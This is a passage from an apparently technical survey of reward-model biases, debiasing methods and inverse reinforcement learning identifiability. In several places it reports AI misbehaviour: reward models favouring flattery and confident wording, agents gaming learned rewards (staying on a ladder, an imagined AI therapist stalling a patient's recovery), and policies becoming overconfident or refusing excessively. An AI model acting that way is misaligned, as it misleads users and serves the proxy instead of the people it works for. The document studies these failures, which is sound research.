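Some format cues are easy to count, including the line breaks, exclamation marks and double asterisks for bold text that *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) measures. Other cues are so strange that researchers are unlikely to look for them. Lamparth and colleagues report an audit by Wang and colleagues of the top-ranked reward model on RewardBench2. Wang's team rewrote answers to add one attribute at a time while keeping the length the same, then compared the reward model's scores with the verdicts of a strong language model acting as a judge. For 10 of 17 attributes, the reward model scored the rewritten answers higher while the judge preferred the originals. These attributes included triple spaces between words and an invented quotation from a named official.

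Fein and colleagues found that all five of their reward models favored confident wording. The researchers added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the start of some answers. When the correct answer carried this phrase, the models' accuracy in ranking it above a wrong one fell by an average of 22.6%. Between two wrong answers, the models usually scored the confident one higher, although the hedged one would do less harm. Hedging also adds words, so a length penalty counts against hedged answers too.

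### Flattery

Sycophancy is the tendency of a language model to agree with a user even when the user is wrong. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become excessively flattering. Fein and colleagues tested whether reward models encourage sycophancy by taking questions on which each reward model had scored the correct answer highest and adding a user's suggested answer. When the suggestion was wrong, the reward models favored it in 24% to 63% of cases. The DeBERTa model was the worst, but one of the recent models reached 58%.

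Shapira and colleagues trace the problem to the preference data. When a prompt states a false belief, the possible answers can be divided into those that agree with the user and those that correct the user. Only comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one can make the reward model favor either group. If the Bradley-Terry model is right and there is unlimited data, the agreeing answers get the higher average reward exactly when the log-odds that raters choose the agreeing answer, averaged over these comparisons, are positive.

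The average log-odds that raters choose the agreeing answer can be negative even when that answer wins most comparisons. Suppose raters choose it 60% of the time in nine comparisons and 1% of the time in a tenth, where it is outrageous. The log-odds are 0.41 in each of the first nine and −4.60 in the last, so their average is slightly negative. The learned reward is then higher, on average, for the correcting answer.

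Training makes agreement more common wherever agreeing answers have a higher average reward than correcting ones, by the first-order rule in the introduction. Shapira and colleagues checked how often this happens by generating 64 answers of each kind to each of many prompts and scoring them with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. As N grew, best-of-N selection increased sycophancy on those prompts and reduced it on the others. Shapira and colleagues suspect that the problem is worse when the person who wrote a prompt also labels the answers, because that person may believe the mistake in the prompt.

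They also derive the smallest correction that stops training from increasing agreement. Let m₁ be the average of exp(r/β) over the initial model's agreeing answers and m₀ the same average over its correcting answers, where β is the strength of the KL penalty. The correction subtracts

λ = max(0, β log(m₁/m₀))

from the reward of every agreeing answer. When m₁ is larger, this multiplies the weight of the agreeing group by m₀/m₁, so both groups grow by the same factor and their shares stay where they started. Of all the policies that don't increase agreement, the result is the closest in KL divergence to the one that ordinary RLHF would produce. Shapira and colleagues have not yet tried the correction in training. It requires a detector that recognizes agreement with a false belief, and a policy optimized against an imperfect detector may learn to agree in ways the detector misses.

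### Recombining answers from different prompts

Liu and colleagues try to stop the reward model from learning such cues in the first place. In their causal diagram, the prompt and the two answers determine a contextual signal S, which measures how much better one answer meets the prompt than the other. The two answers alone determine an artifact A, such as a difference in length or bold text. People's choice between the answers should depend only on S, but S and A may be as inseparable in ordinary preference data as washing and racking were in the kitchen recordings.

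Their method, RRM, breaks the association by mixing answers from different prompts. Suppose a prompt asks how to boil an egg. RRM combines the prompt's two answers with two from a prompt about taxes and two from a prompt about Rome, which makes six answers and 15 possible pairs. The original pair keeps its label. Eight pairs contain one egg answer and one off-topic answer, and RRM always labels the egg answer as better, even if it lost in the original pair. The remaining six pairs contain two off-topic answers, and RRM labels them as ties.

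These additions make length nearly useless for predicting which answer wins. In the eight mixed pairs, half of the winners and half of the losers are originally preferred answers and the rest are originally rejected ones, so neither side is longer on average. A rule that picks the longer answer is right about half the time on these pairs. If it was right on 80% of the original pairs, its accuracy over all nine pairs with a winner falls to about 53%. Training on the ties directly penalizes any difference in score that comes from length.

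RRM raised accuracy on RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench2, from 80.6% to 84.2%. Liu and colleagues also used the ordinary reward model and RRM to train language models with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains directly on preference pairs without a reinforcement learning loop. On AlpacaEval 2, where another language model compares answers and the score adjusts for length, the win rate rose from 33.5% with the ordinary reward model to 52.5% with RRM.

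Liu and colleagues overstate their result when they claim that, with the extra pairs, the artifact no longer has any causal effect on the predicted preference. A flexible model could learn to reward length only in answers that are on topic. It would then get all eight mixed pairs right by recognizing the topic, score the off-topic pairs as ties, and still favor the longer answer in the original pair. The added labels don't rule this out, though whether a network learns such a rule is an empirical question. The method also assumes that the cue doesn't depend on the prompt. Flattery does, because whether an answer agrees with a user depends on what that user believes. An answer about taxes neither agrees nor disagrees with someone who is wrong about eggs, so recombining answers gives the reward model hardly any information about sycophancy.

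### Separating causal from non-causal factors

CausalRM, the method of Yang and colleagues, changes the reward model instead of the data. In their causal graph, a prompt and answer give rise to causal factors, which determine the true reward, and non-causal factors such as length and style. In an ordinary reward model, both kinds affect the score. CausalRM splits the representation h into two parts, z_c for the causal factors and z_n for the rest, and the reward head receives only z_c. Training minimizes

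L_pref + a·KL_c + b·L_rec + c·KL_n − d·L_adv,

where a, b, c and d are positive weights. The first term is the usual Bradley-Terry loss, computed from z_c. KL_c limits how much information z_c can carry, which should squeeze out anything the reward doesn't need, and KL_n does the same for z_n. L_rec is the error in reconstructing h from the two parts together, so the network can't simply discard most of the representation. L_adv is the loss of a second predictor, the adversary, which tries to guess people's preferences from z_n. The adversary learns to make this loss small, while the encoder that produces z_n learns to make it large, so that z_n ends up with no information about preferences.

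Yang and colleagues trained reward models on math solutions and on dialogue. On math problems from the same sources as the training data, CausalRM ranked 70.1% of pairs correctly, compared with 67.9% for a standard reward model. On other math benchmarks, the figures were 85.6% and 83.0%. The gap widened after reinforcement learning. Policies trained with CausalRM solved 74.0% of problems from the training sources and 89.6% of the others, compared with 67.8% and 83.1% for policies trained with the standard model.

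InfoRM, a rival method in the same experiment, shows reward misidentification especially clearly. It also limits the information in the representation but doesn't split it. It ranked 66.1% of the familiar pairs correctly, less than two points below the standard model. But the policy trained with it solved only 48.0% of the problems, down from 66.9% for the language model before any reinforcement learning. The predicted reward and the true accuracy diverged during training.

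To test for sycophancy, Yang and colleagues put "Sure, here is the response:" in front of 80% of the preferred answers and 20% of the rejected ones in the training data, then added it equally often to both kinds in the test data. The standard model's accuracy fell by 11.4 points and CausalRM's by 1.7. The smaller drop shows that CausalRM is more resistant to a stock phrase, which is a format cue, but the test doesn't show whether it would reward agreement with a false belief.

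It's not obvious why the method works as well as it does. Its only information about what is causal comes from the preference labels, which a spurious cue also predicts in the training data. The preference loss therefore pulls the cue into z_c, and the adversary pushes it out of z_n, even though it belongs there. Only the limit on information in z_c counters this, by discouraging the network from keeping a cue that adds little to the information already there. In effect, the method separates features that predict the labels from features that don't. If a cue always accompanies the goal, the five terms can't separate the two.

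### Removing length after training

Other methods correct a reward model after training. The simplest, a calibration method by Huang and colleagues, scores a large collection of answers, fits a smooth curve of score against length, and subtracts the curve's value at each answer's length from that answer's score. Afterwards, length and score are almost uncorrelated in that collection.

Fein and colleagues instead edit the reward model's representation. They feed it padded and unpadded correct answers to the same questions, average the representations in each group, and take the difference between the two averages. Scaled to unit length, this difference is a direction p that roughly represents verbosity. For any new answer with representation h, they compute

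h′ = h − (p·h)p

and give h′ to the reward head. The subtraction removes everything in h that lies along p. With the DeBERTa model, it cut the rank correlation between score and length on RewardBench2 from 0.61 to 0.07. The average accuracy of the five reward models on that benchmark slipped from 70.1% to 69.3%.

The same approach reduced the preference for confident wording but failed for sycophancy. Removing a direction for agreement could not reduce the reward models' preference for wrong suggestions without some other harm, such as also reducing their preference for correct ones. The models represent agreement with the user along the same direction as useful information about the answer.

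### How selection can undo a correction

Lamparth and colleagues tested both corrections under best-of-N selection in May 2026. (Fein and Lamparth co-wrote both papers, so this isn't an independent test of the representation method.) They took prompts from AlpacaEval and math problems from GSM8K, generated 64 answers to each, and selected the answer that each of the five reward models scored highest. On AlpacaEval, calibration appeared to work. The average absolute correlation between score and length, over all answers to all prompts together, fell from 0.316 to 0.037.

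Best-of-N selection, however, compares only answers to the same prompt. The table therefore gives the correlation within each set of 64 answers, averaged over prompts, and the accuracy of the chosen answers on GSM8K. The three numbers in each cell are for the original reward model, the calibrated one, and the one with the verbosity direction removed.

| Reward model | Correlation, AlpacaEval | Correlation, GSM8K | Accuracy, GSM8K |
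|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.168 / 0.048 / 0.005 | 0.297 / 0.015 / −0.005 | 32.8% / 32.3% / 36.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.061 / −0.099 / −0.011 | 0.030 / 0.146 / 0.001 | 71.5% / 67.9% / 71.3% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.134 / −0.065 / 0.087 | 0.022 / 0.112 / −0.007 | 68.3% / 68.3% / 68.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.065 / −0.138 / 0.032 | −0.005 / 0.134 / −0.008 | 71.9% / 71.3% / 71.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.088 / −0.228 / 0.041 | −0.024 / 0.074 / −0.013 | 65.8% / 66.2% / 65.7% |

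On AlpacaEval, three of the four recent reward models depended more on length after calibration than before, now favoring short answers. On GSM8K, all four depended more on length, favoring long answers. The correction often changed the direction of the bias as well as strengthening it.

Subtracting a length trend fitted across different questions can introduce a new length bias. For example, one question has answers of 100 and 200 words, which score 1.0 and 1.1, and another has answers of 500 and 600 words, which score 3.0 and 3.1. The longer answer to each question scores 0.1 higher. A straight line fitted to all four points rises by 0.48 per 100 words, mainly because the second question's answers are both longer and higher-scoring than the first's. Subtracting the line makes the overall correlation zero, but each longer answer now scores 0.38 lower than the shorter one. Selection compares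 answers to the same question, so the difference between the questions would not have affected it. Removing that difference creates a bias toward short answers almost four times as strong as the original bias toward long ones. If harder questions get longer answers and lower scores, as seems likely in math, the line slopes downward and subtracting it adds a bonus for length.

Adding a constant to the score of every answer to one prompt also leaves the best policy in reinforcement learning unchanged. Fein and colleagues' method probably did better because it compares long and short answers to the same question. The doubt about calibration also applies to the evidence that CausalRM ignores length. Yang and colleagues grouped preferred answers to many problems by length and found that the average score hardly varied between groups, but this is weak evidence of how the model ranks several answers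 to one problem.

Measuring the correlation within prompts would fix this mistake, but correcting for one cue can also shift optimization pressure to another, which Lamparth and colleagues call reward bias substitution. They trained a small language model with reinforcement learning on a Skywork reward model, subtracting λ points for every 100 tokens (word fragments) in an answer, with four runs at each setting.

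| Measure | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean answer length (tokens) | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Multiple-choice accuracy (MMLU) | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Free-form accuracy (TriviaQA) | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Mean stated confidence | 80% | 82% | 84% |

With the strongest penalty, the model gave shorter answers, stated more confidence in them and was wrong more often. Without the penalty, its accuracy and confidence stayed close to those of the initial model, so reinforcement learning alone wasn't responsible. Lamparth and colleagues think the penalty discouraged hedging, while the reward model already favored confident wording. They didn't measure whether confidence had more influence on the scores of the trained model's answers. The size of the accuracy loss is also uncertain, since the 95% interval for the final TriviaQA accuracy runs from 29% to 52%. The experiment covers only one reward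 model and one language model.

Other cues could take over in the same way. When Miao and colleagues retested the length penalty of Singhal and colleagues, quality still declined late in training, and the answers showed excessive refusals instead. Flattery could be another such cue. In a set of answers to people who described a personal conflict in which Reddit users had judged them at fault, those that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after adjusting for the model and the post. Training toward shorter answers might therefore favor flattery, although sycophancy did not change significantly in the reinforcement learning experiment.

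Lamparth and colleagues prove that no test on a fixed set of answers can reliably detect substitution, even if the tester knows the true reward of every answer. They construct four cases with the same reward model, correction and test data but different initial policies. After optimization, the correction succeeds in the first case, succeeds with a side effect in the second, shifts the bias in the third, and lowers quality without shifting the bias in the fourth. The test can't distinguish these cases because the initial policy determines which answers the optimizer can reach, and the test data contain no information about that policy. Unlike Fluri and colleagues' theorems in the previous section, which concern a reward model's error, this theorem concerns the attempt to repair the model.

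To test a bias correction, researchers need to optimize a policy with and without it, then compare the true quality of the answers and the other cues in them, including at least confidence and sycophancy. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published studies of bias correction and found none that reported all of this. Even a full comparison covers only the cues measured.

### When length is a sign of quality

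All these corrections treat length as irrelevant to quality, but a proof with a missing step is worse than a complete one, and it's also shorter. Suppose the length of an answer is i + p, where i is useful information and p is padding, and suppose the two vary independently and by the same amount. A perfect reward model would score i alone. Its scores would still rise with length, by half a point per unit, because on average half of any extra length is information. Removing this correlation leaves

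i − ½(i + p) = ½(i − p).

The corrected reward has no correlation with length, but it penalizes padding as heavily as it rewards information. If i and p are normally distributed, it ranks only 75% of pairs correctly, down from 100% before the correction.

The correlation alone cannot show whether a reward model is in this position or is rewarding length itself. Lamparth and colleagues suggest applying increasing fractions of the correction and measuring the quality of the optimized policy at each one. If a smaller fraction improves quality and the full correction lowers it, the full correction was too large. If every fraction lowers quality, the correction has removed something useful, as in the example above. They did not run this test on the AllenAI reward model, where it would have been informative. That model already slightly favored short answers on AlpacaEval, and both corrections made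 its choices worse. In length-adjusted comparisons with its original choices, the new ones won 48.7% of the time after calibration and 46.2% after removal of the verbosity direction.

Fein and colleagues therefore aim for a reward that doesn't depend on length when answers are equally correct, rather than one that is uncorrelated with length. Under this standard, padding alone can't make a reward model favor a wrong answer over a right one. School math suits the standard because a language model can lengthen a solution without changing whether it is correct. Lengthening advice or an essay usually changes the content too, and there is no answer key to show whether the change improved it.

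## Rewards recovered from demonstrations when the dynamics change

Suppose a robot can leave its starting point by two exits. The right exit leads to a goal one step away with a reward of 1, and the left exit leads to a dead end with no reward. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, going right has a return of 0.9 and going left has a return of 0, so an expert goes right. A reward for being at the goal explains this choice, but so does a reward for each action equal to its advantage. An action's advantage is the expected return from taking it minus the return from the best action, which is 0 for going right and −0.9 for going left. A robot rewarded with these advantages also goes right, so we can't tell from recordings of the expert which reward is the true one.

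If someone swaps the exits, the robot rewarded for being at the goal goes left. The robot with the advantage reward still goes right and ends up in the dead end, because it is still penalized 0.9 for going left.

Advantages are a case of potential shaping in which the potential is V(s), the best achievable return from each state. V is 0.9 at the start, 1 at the goal and 0 at the dead end. Shaping makes the reward for going right 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0.9 = 0 and the reward for going left 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0.9 = −0.9. If the robot recomputed these rewards with the exits' new destinations after the swap, it would get −0.9 for right and 0 for left, and it would find the goal. The advantage reward fails because it gives each action a fixed number computed from the old dynamics.

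### Disentangled rewards

Fu and colleagues prove two theorems about disentangled rewards, which have the same optimal policy as the true reward under every dynamics in a given set. Both theorems assume that the true reward depends only on the current state. The expert chooses each action with a probability that rises with its value, so two rewards with the same optimal policy must agree on how much better one action is than another.

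Theorem 5.1 shows that a learned reward is disentangled with respect to all dynamics if it depends only on the state, it gives the optimal policy under the training dynamics, and those dynamics are decomposable. Two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step. If A is linked to B and B to C, then A is also linked to C. The dynamics are decomposable if every state is linked to every other.

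The proof starts from the fact that two rewards with the same optimal policy differ only by shaping. For some function f and every action, the learned reward r′ therefore satisfies

r′(s) − r(s) = γE[f(s′)] − f(s).

The left side does not depend on the action, so the expected value of f at the next state must be the same for every action. If the dynamics are deterministic, all states reachable from s in one step have the same f. Because the links connect all states, f is constant. The learned reward then differs from the true one only by a constant, which does not change the policy.

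A state-only reward can still fail without the links. Suppose the goal and the dead end both lead back to the start. No state offers a choice between moving to the start and moving to the goal, so the two are not linked. A reward of 1.8 at the start, −1 at the goal and −2 at the dead end then fits the expert's behavior exactly as well as the true rewards of 0, 1 and 0. But if a new environment also allows waiting at the start, a robot using this reward will wait there forever and collect 1.8 per step. If the expert could have waited during the recordings, its choice to leave would have ruled this reward out. Fu and colleagues note that the condition holds if the agent can stay put in any state and can eventually get from any state to any other.

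Theorem 5.2 is the converse: a reward that is disentangled with respect to all dynamics must depend only on the state. It cannot depend on actions because, in an environment where all actions have the same effect, they are equally good under the true reward, so a learned reward that is higher for one of them has the wrong optimal policy. The theorem as stated is too strong, because it also excludes rewards that depend on the next state. The shaped reward r(s) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) depends on the next state, and Ng and colleagues had proved that it keeps the optimal policy under any dynamics.

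### How AIRL separates reward from value

In adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), the algorithm of Fu and colleagues, the classifier, or discriminator, gives each transition a probability D of coming from the expert and not from the current policy π:

D(s, a, s′) = exp f(s, a, s′) / (exp f(s, a, s′) + π(a | s)),

where f is the part that it learns. The policy's reward is log D − log(1 − D), which simplifies to f(s, a, s′) − log π(a | s). The second term is a bonus for randomness.

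Once the policy matches the expert, the best discriminator outputs ½ every time. This requires exp f to equal π(a | s), so f is the log probability that the expert takes the action. For slightly random experts, this is a version of the advantage. With the two exits, such an expert goes right 71% of the time, and f is −0.34 for right and −1.24 for left, which differ by 0.9 as before. If f can be any function of states and actions, AIRL therefore learns the reward that fails when the exits swap.

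To prevent this, Fu and colleagues build f from two functions of the state:

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s).

If the true reward depends only on the state and transitions are deterministic, the advantage is r(s) + γV(s′) − V(s), which has the same form. Under the decomposability condition, g must then equal r plus a constant, and h must equal V plus a constant. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (Kang, 2026) shows that if h is V + c, then g is r + (1 − γ)c. Developers discard h, which reflects the old dynamics, and train a new policy on g in the new environment.

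### Transfer to a new maze and a damaged robot

Fu and colleagues first tested AIRL in small random environments with 16 states and four actions, where the agent received a reward of 1 for any action in one particular state. AIRL recovered the true reward when its learned reward term g depended only on the state, but recovered a shaped advantage when g could also depend on the action. After they changed the transition probabilities, the state-only reward still led to optimal behavior, while the policy from the state-action reward did little better than random choice.

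They then used two simulated tasks with continuous movement. In the first, a point had to reach a goal by going around the left side of a wall in training and the right side in the test. In the second, a four-legged robot called Ant learned to run, and for the test they shrank and disabled its two front legs. They compared AIRL with generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL). GAIL also trains a policy against a discriminator but recovers no usable reward, so they moved its policy to the new environment unchanged.

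In the maze, only the state-only version of AIRL reached the goal consistently. The state-action version rewarded the agent for following its old path, which the wall now blocked, and GAIL's policy scored −29.9. With the state-only reward, the damaged Ant learned to turn around and crawl on its hind legs, scoring 130.3. It scored −58.8 with GAIL's policy and did not move forward at all with the state-action reward. A policy trained on the true reward scored 315.5, more than twice the state-only score. *oIRL* (2020) also tested AIRL on altered ants, but it transferred the trained policies instead of training new ones on the learned rewards, so its scores do not measure how well the rewards transfer.

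Tests in the original environment had not revealed the problem. On the undamaged Ant, the state-action version of AIRL scored 1,238.6 and GAIL scored 1,358.7, both close to the expert's 1,537.9. The state-only version of AIRL scored slightly less, 1,089.3, so anyone choosing between the two AIRL rewards by these scores would have picked the one that fails on the damaged Ant.

The state-only restriction may not fully explain the transfer. In the maze and Ant tasks, g was a linear function of the state's features, while h was a neural network. Such a simple g can encode little detail about the training environment.

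### When actions matter or outcomes are uncertain

Many true rewards depend on actions. Reacher's reward, for example, penalizes torque, and a state-only reward term g can't represent that penalty. In Half Cheetah, the state-only version of AIRL scored 891.9 even with unchanged dynamics, less than half of the state-action version's 1,839.8.

Letting g depend on the action brings the ambiguity back. If T(s, a) is the state that follows action a, then for any h at all, Kang shows that

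g(s, a) = log π(a | s) − γh(T(s, a)) + h(s)

makes f equal the advantage exactly. When h is zero everywhere, for example, g is the advantage itself.

Econometricians infer people's preferences from the same kind of data, but they usually assume instead that they already know the reward of one action in every state. Kang prefers this assumption. In a well-known study of when to replace a bus engine, the known action is replacement, because the model takes the price of a new engine as given. Magnac and Thesmar proved in 2002 that the expert's choice probabilities and the dynamics then determine all the other rewards, including those that depend on actions. If an assumed reward is wrong, the method produces a shaped reward, which fits the recordings but may fail under new dynamics.

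Random outcomes cause a different problem. Suppose a building has three rooms, X, Y and Z. In every room, an expert can either press a button that sends it to X or Y with equal probability, or walk to Z. The true reward is 1 in X and 0 in Y. A reward that swaps these two values explains the expert's choices equally well, because the expert never chooses between X and Y. In a new building with a separate door to each room, a robot with the swapped reward would pick Y over X. Theorem 5.1 implies that this can't happen, since the reward depends only on the state and all three rooms are linked. But the step in its proof from equal expected values to equal values at each possible next state is valid only if actions have deterministic outcomes.

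Kang states the stronger condition that random dynamics require, which is that a function must be constant if its expected value at the next state never depends on the action. This condition probably held in the 16-state environments, because requiring equal expected values across four actions gives three equations per state, or 48 equations for 16 unknown values. When transition probabilities are drawn randomly, only constant functions are likely to satisfy them all.

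Random outcomes also prevent AIRL from fitting the advantage exactly, because f depends on where the agent lands and the advantage does not. *Enhancing Inverse Reinforcement Learning through Encoding Dynamic Information in Reward Shaping* (2024) reports that methods of this kind perform much worse when outcomes are random and can produce risk-seeking behavior. It proposes learning a model of the dynamics and using the model's predictions in the shaping term. Kang points out that this kind of repair makes an exact fit possible but does not resolve the ambiguity. In the three-room building, a perfect model of the button would not reveal whether the expert prefers X or Y.

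Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, object to the decomposability condition itself. Their counterexample has three states. The middle state leads to each of the three with probability ⅓, and each outer state leads only to itself. They argue that AIRL cannot recover the reward here, even though all three states are linked. This is correct if the next state is random, as with the button. If the expert chooses the next state through three deterministic actions, the original proof applies.

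They propose to replace the links with the condition rank(P − I) = |S| − 1, where P is the matrix of transition probabilities under the expert's policy, I is the identity matrix and |S| is the number of states. Under this condition, a function whose value at each state equals its expected value at the next state must be constant. But the condition is not sufficient, because the robot that returns to the start from both the goal and the dead end satisfies it, and the false reward of 1.8, −1 and −2 still fits the expert. They solve the equations for the case where the learned reward has no error, which is close to assuming what they need to prove.

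Zhang and colleagues also examine which reinforcement learning algorithm to use inside AIRL. Soft actor-critic (SAC) learns efficiently and gives the policy a bonus for randomness. They prove that when SAC is used, the recovered reward contains an extra term that depends on the expert's policy, and therefore on the old dynamics. They recommend learning the reward with an algorithm without this bonus and using SAC only to train the new policy. They assume that the expert maximized the reward alone. If the expert's objective also includes the bonus, as in the framework of Fu and colleagues, the extra term disappears.

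A change in the discount factor can do as much damage as a change in the dynamics. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) considers adding γX to the reward at one step and subtracting X at the next. The two changes cancel for an agent with discount factor γ, but for an agent with a different factor γ′ they add up to (γ − γ′)X, which can outweigh the rest of the reward because X can be any size.

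### Removing the dynamics from a state-action reward

Luo, Cao and Yu (2022), in *Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble*, try to make rewards transferable without restricting them to functions of state alone. They reason that a discriminator can learn a shaped state-action reward only if it can infer, at least implicitly, the next state. Their method, DARL, therefore tries to withhold that information from the discriminator.

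One network encodes the state and another encodes the action, and the discriminator receives only the combined encoding z. A separate network is trained to predict the next state from z, while the encoders learn to make its predictions fit the actual next state no better than next states shuffled in from other transitions. This penalty, weighted by a coefficient η, approximately minimizes the mutual information between z and the next state, which measures how much one reveals about the other.

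DARL addresses a second weakness of adversarial methods. The discriminator trains against the current policy, so by the end of training it can distinguish good policies from the expert but can no longer recognize bad ones. In a GAIL run on Half Cheetah, discriminators from late in training gave higher rewards to poor behavior than to good. A new policy starts out poor, so such a reward misdirects its training from the beginning. Fu and colleagues had reduced this problem by mixing in transitions from the previous 20 rounds. DARL saves a copy of the discriminator every five rounds and averages the rewards from all the copies.

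To test transfer, the researchers varied the strength of gravity in four simulated running and hopping tasks. They trained a new policy on each learned reward and counted the updates that improved the policy under both the learned and the true reward, or under neither. The table gives these as a share of all updates.

| Task | DARL | AIRL, state-only | AIRL, state-action | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
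| Ant | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.26 |
| Half Cheetah | 0.92 | 0.29 | 0.51 | 0.63 |
| Hopper | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.24 | 0.70 |
| Walker2d | 0.94 | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.60 |

Policies trained on DARL's rewards performed about as well as policies trained on the true reward. AIRL's scores were low, but this could be due to forgetting rather than its state-only reward, because AIRL used only its last discriminator while DARL averaged about 100. The Half Cheetah results are better evidence for DARL's penalty. Without the penalty (η = 0), DARL learned to run under the original gravity but learned nothing once gravity changed.

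η is difficult to choose because too small a value leaves information about the dynamics in the encoding, while too large a value removes information that the reward needs. Some conflict seems unavoidable. For example, a robot's current speed helps to predict its next state, but it is also most of what a reward for running depends on. DARL has no counterpart to Theorem 5.1 giving conditions under which the penalty removes the shaping and leaves the true reward intact.

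### Means mistaken for ends

AIRL represents expected future reward in h, separately from the reward in g, but the usual method of learning from preferences has no separate term for it. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, study what happens when people judge a short clip partly by how promising its final state is. In their model, a person compares clips by the rewards collected in each plus V, the expected future reward from its final state, whereas under the Bradley-Terry model only the collected rewards count.

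They prove that if every comparison is between two single steps from the same state, and the comparisons connect all the states, then with unlimited data the learned reward equals V plus a constant. Longer clips produce a mixture of the true reward and V. A reward equal to V depends only on the state, yet it can fail even when the dynamics stay the same, because it adds the state's value at every step the agent stays there. Potential shaping is harmless under unchanged dynamics because it subtracts that value again when the agent leaves.

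The example has three states. From a common state with reward 0, each attempt to leave succeeds with a small probability ε and takes the agent to a stepping stone with reward −1. There the agent can stay or move to a goal with reward M, which returns it to the common state. If M is 100 and ε is 1/100, a full round takes 102 steps on average and earns 99, or about 0.97 per step. Now suppose the learned reward for the stepping stone is 5 instead of −1. Under this reward, staying there earns 5 per step, while going around earns only 105/102, or about 1.03. An agent that optimizes the learned reward therefore stays on the stepping stone forever and gets a true reward of −1 per step, the worst possible result.

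Marklund and colleagues prove that mixing even a small fixed share of V into the reward has this effect once M is large enough and ε small enough. This can happen when the agent can't return to high-reward states often but can easily remain in a state that is useful only as a step toward them. They cite a 2018 experiment by Ibarz and colleagues with the video game Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player has to use a ladder on the way to a key. The learned reward was high on the way up, and the agent stayed on the top rung. They also imagine an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder that keeps persuading a patient to resist a compulsion for a minute and never builds up to longer periods, because a cured patient would leave.

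Mistaking the advantage for the reward does less harm in theory. Marklund and colleagues cite Knox and colleagues (2024), who note that using the exact advantage as the reward preserves the optimal policy. But in Knox's experiments, agents did poorly when the learned reward only approximated the advantage. The theorem about V assumes that people know V exactly, and Marklund and colleagues expect their definition of a mixture to be too strict for real settings.

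### Spurious features of the state

A state-only reward can also depend on the wrong part of the state. In the kitchen example, the state includes both whether a dish is clean and whether it is on the rack, so a reward for racking satisfies AIRL's restriction as well as a reward for washing does. The theorems rule out the racking reward only if the fit is exact in every state, including those with a dirty dish on the rack, but the recordings contain no such state. Kang notes that g is unconstrained in states where no observed transition begins, so its value there depends on how the network generalizes.

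The transfer tests for AIRL could not have detected this kind of mistake. In the maze, Fu and colleagues moved the wall but not the goal, so a reward for reaching the goal's coordinates would have passed as easily as a reward for reaching the goal itself. A test that moved the goal would distinguish the two rewards. DARL's penalty doesn't help in the dishes example either. A dish on the rack will still be there a moment later, and a clean dish will still be clean, so both features help to predict the next state and the penalty discourages both.

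## Demonstrations collected under several dynamics

In the example with two exits, recordings made after the swap would have shown which reward the expert had, because the expert would then choose a different exit under each reward. Demonstrations from a second environment can therefore remove ambiguity that no amount of data from the first could, provided that the expert has the same reward in both.

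### Two buildings with swapped buttons

Suppose a building has two rooms, A and B, and each room has two buttons. The left button always leads to A and the right button to B. The expert gets a reward of 1 for each step in A and nothing in B, and has a discount factor of 0.9. It is slightly random, like the experts of Fu and colleagues, and presses the better button 71% of the time.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch proved in 2021 which rewards explain such a policy, and Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, build on their result. Choose any number v(s) for each state. Then the reward

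r(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

makes the observed policy π optimal, with v(s) as the value of each state. The sum runs over the possible next states, and λ, the temperature, sets how random the expert is (λ = 1 in this building). The terms in v are potential shaping, so one expert leaves as many free numbers as there are states.

Let p = v(A) − v(B). Every reward in the family then makes A worth p more than B, and pressing left worth 0.9(1 − p) more than pressing right. The true reward has p = 1. With p = 0, the reward is for pressing the left button and the room doesn't matter. Under either reward, the expert would press left 71% of the time.

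In a second building the buttons are swapped, and an expert with the same reward presses right 71% of the time. Let x be the values of the rooms in the first building and y their values in the second. Both buildings must give the same reward for each room and button, which yields four equations:

| Room and button | Equation |
|---|---|
| A, left | (x_A − 0.9x_A) − (y_A − 0.9y_B) = −0.9 |
| A, right | (x_A − 0.9x_B) − (y_A − 0.9y_A) = 0.9 |
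| B, left | (x_B − 0.9x_A) − (y_B − 0.9y_B) = −0.9 |
| B, right | (x_B − 0.9x_B) − (y_B − 0.9y_A) = 0.9 |

The right-hand sides are each button's log probability in the second building minus its log probability in the first. Subtracting the third equation from the first gives x_A − x_B = y_A − y_B. Subtracting the second from the first gives (x_A − x_B) + (y_A − y_B) = 2. Both differences are therefore 1, so p = 1 and the buttons themselves are worth nothing. The fourth equation adds no information, so the rewards are determined only up to a constant added to all of them.

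### The rank condition

For any two environments with the same states and actions, Rolland and colleagues stack these equations into one matrix. Each action a contributes the rows

[I − γ₁P₁ₐ, I − γ₂P₂ₐ],

where I is the identity matrix, and P₁ₐ and P₂ₐ contain the transition probabilities for that action in the two environments. The experts' policies determine the reward up to a constant if and only if this matrix has rank 2|S| − 1, where |S| is the number of states. For the two buildings the rank is 3, as required. Cao and colleagues had an equivalent condition, but it was hard to check.

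A second expert in the same environment can also be enough if it has a different discount factor. In the first building, for an expert with a factor of 0.5, pressing left is worth 0.5(1 − p) more than pressing right, which equals 0.9(1 − p) only if p = 1. In general, this works under the condition Kang gives for recovering a state-only reward from a single environment with random outcomes.

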